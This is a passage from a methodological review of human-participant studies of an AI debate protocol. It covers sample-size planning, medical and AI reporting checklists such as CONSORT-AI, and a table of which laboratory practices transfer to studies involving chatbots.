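The advice on sample size is also ambiguous for this kind of study. It is to plan for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when researchers have no better information. But 0.3 standard deviations is about 14 percentage points for single verdicts and about 5 for each judge's average over ten questions, so the team should set its target in percentage points. More seriously, none of the 33 items covers how many questions a study needs.

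*Principles and Guidelines* acknowledges other limits. Nobody has tested whether following it improves research, and it hasn't been through a pilot or a systematic review by the field. Small teams may find it too demanding, and its items depend on each other so much that adopting only some may not work well.

Medical standards have been used much more. CONSORT lists what a report of a randomised trial should contain, and SPIRIT does the same for the trial's plan. Their 2020 extensions for AI, CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI, add the version of the system, how people interacted with it and how the researchers will handle updates. *Principles and Guidelines* criticises both for assuming a medical setting and a system that doesn't change. *ELEVATE-GenAI* (2025) summarises TRIPOD-LLM, a newer medical checklist for language models. Its 19 main items and 50 sub-items include the prompts and the role of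 human evaluators.

These are mainly reporting standards, so researchers can satisfy them with a badly designed trial by describing its faults in full. AI conferences ask for less. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) compared two major conference checklists with 22 concerns about evaluation and found no specific item for 14 of them. For studies with human participants, the checklists cover the instructions participants receive and their pay. The debate team would do best to plan with *Principles and Guidelines*, report with CONSORT-AI, and add its own calculation for questions and rules for failed conversations.

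### Which laboratory practices transfer

| Practice | Does it transfer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, with everyone analysed as assigned | Unchanged | It is fair even if every conversation is different |
| Measuring ability and beliefs before assignment | Unchanged | The system can't have affected them |
| Treating both people and questions as samples | Unchanged | A protocol may suit some questions better than others |
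| Choosing the main outcome in advance | Unchanged | The verdict is well defined even if the transcript is unpredictable |
| Preregistering the materials | With changes | Researchers can file the rules that produce a conversation but not its text |
| Keeping the treatment constant | With changes | Researchers need a fixed model version and a plan in case it disappears |
| Comprehension and attention checks | With changes | Exclusions have to come before assignment, because the system can affect who fails later |
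| Testing each person in both conditions | With changes | It suits similar systems, but using AI can affect later work without it |
| Bonuses for accuracy | With changes | They also reward secret AI use, so they need supervision or monitoring |
| Blind scoring | With changes | Transcripts reveal the protocol, but researchers can hide the right answer and the verdict |
| Showing everyone identical material | Fails | The system's replies depend on what each person types |
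| Hiding from participants whether they have AI | Fails | They can see that they are talking to a chatbot |
| A short break to remove carryover | Fails | People don't forget how to prompt a system or what they learned from it |
| Treating a coherent answer as proof of a human participant | Fails | Language models write coherent answers and pass ordinary attention checks |
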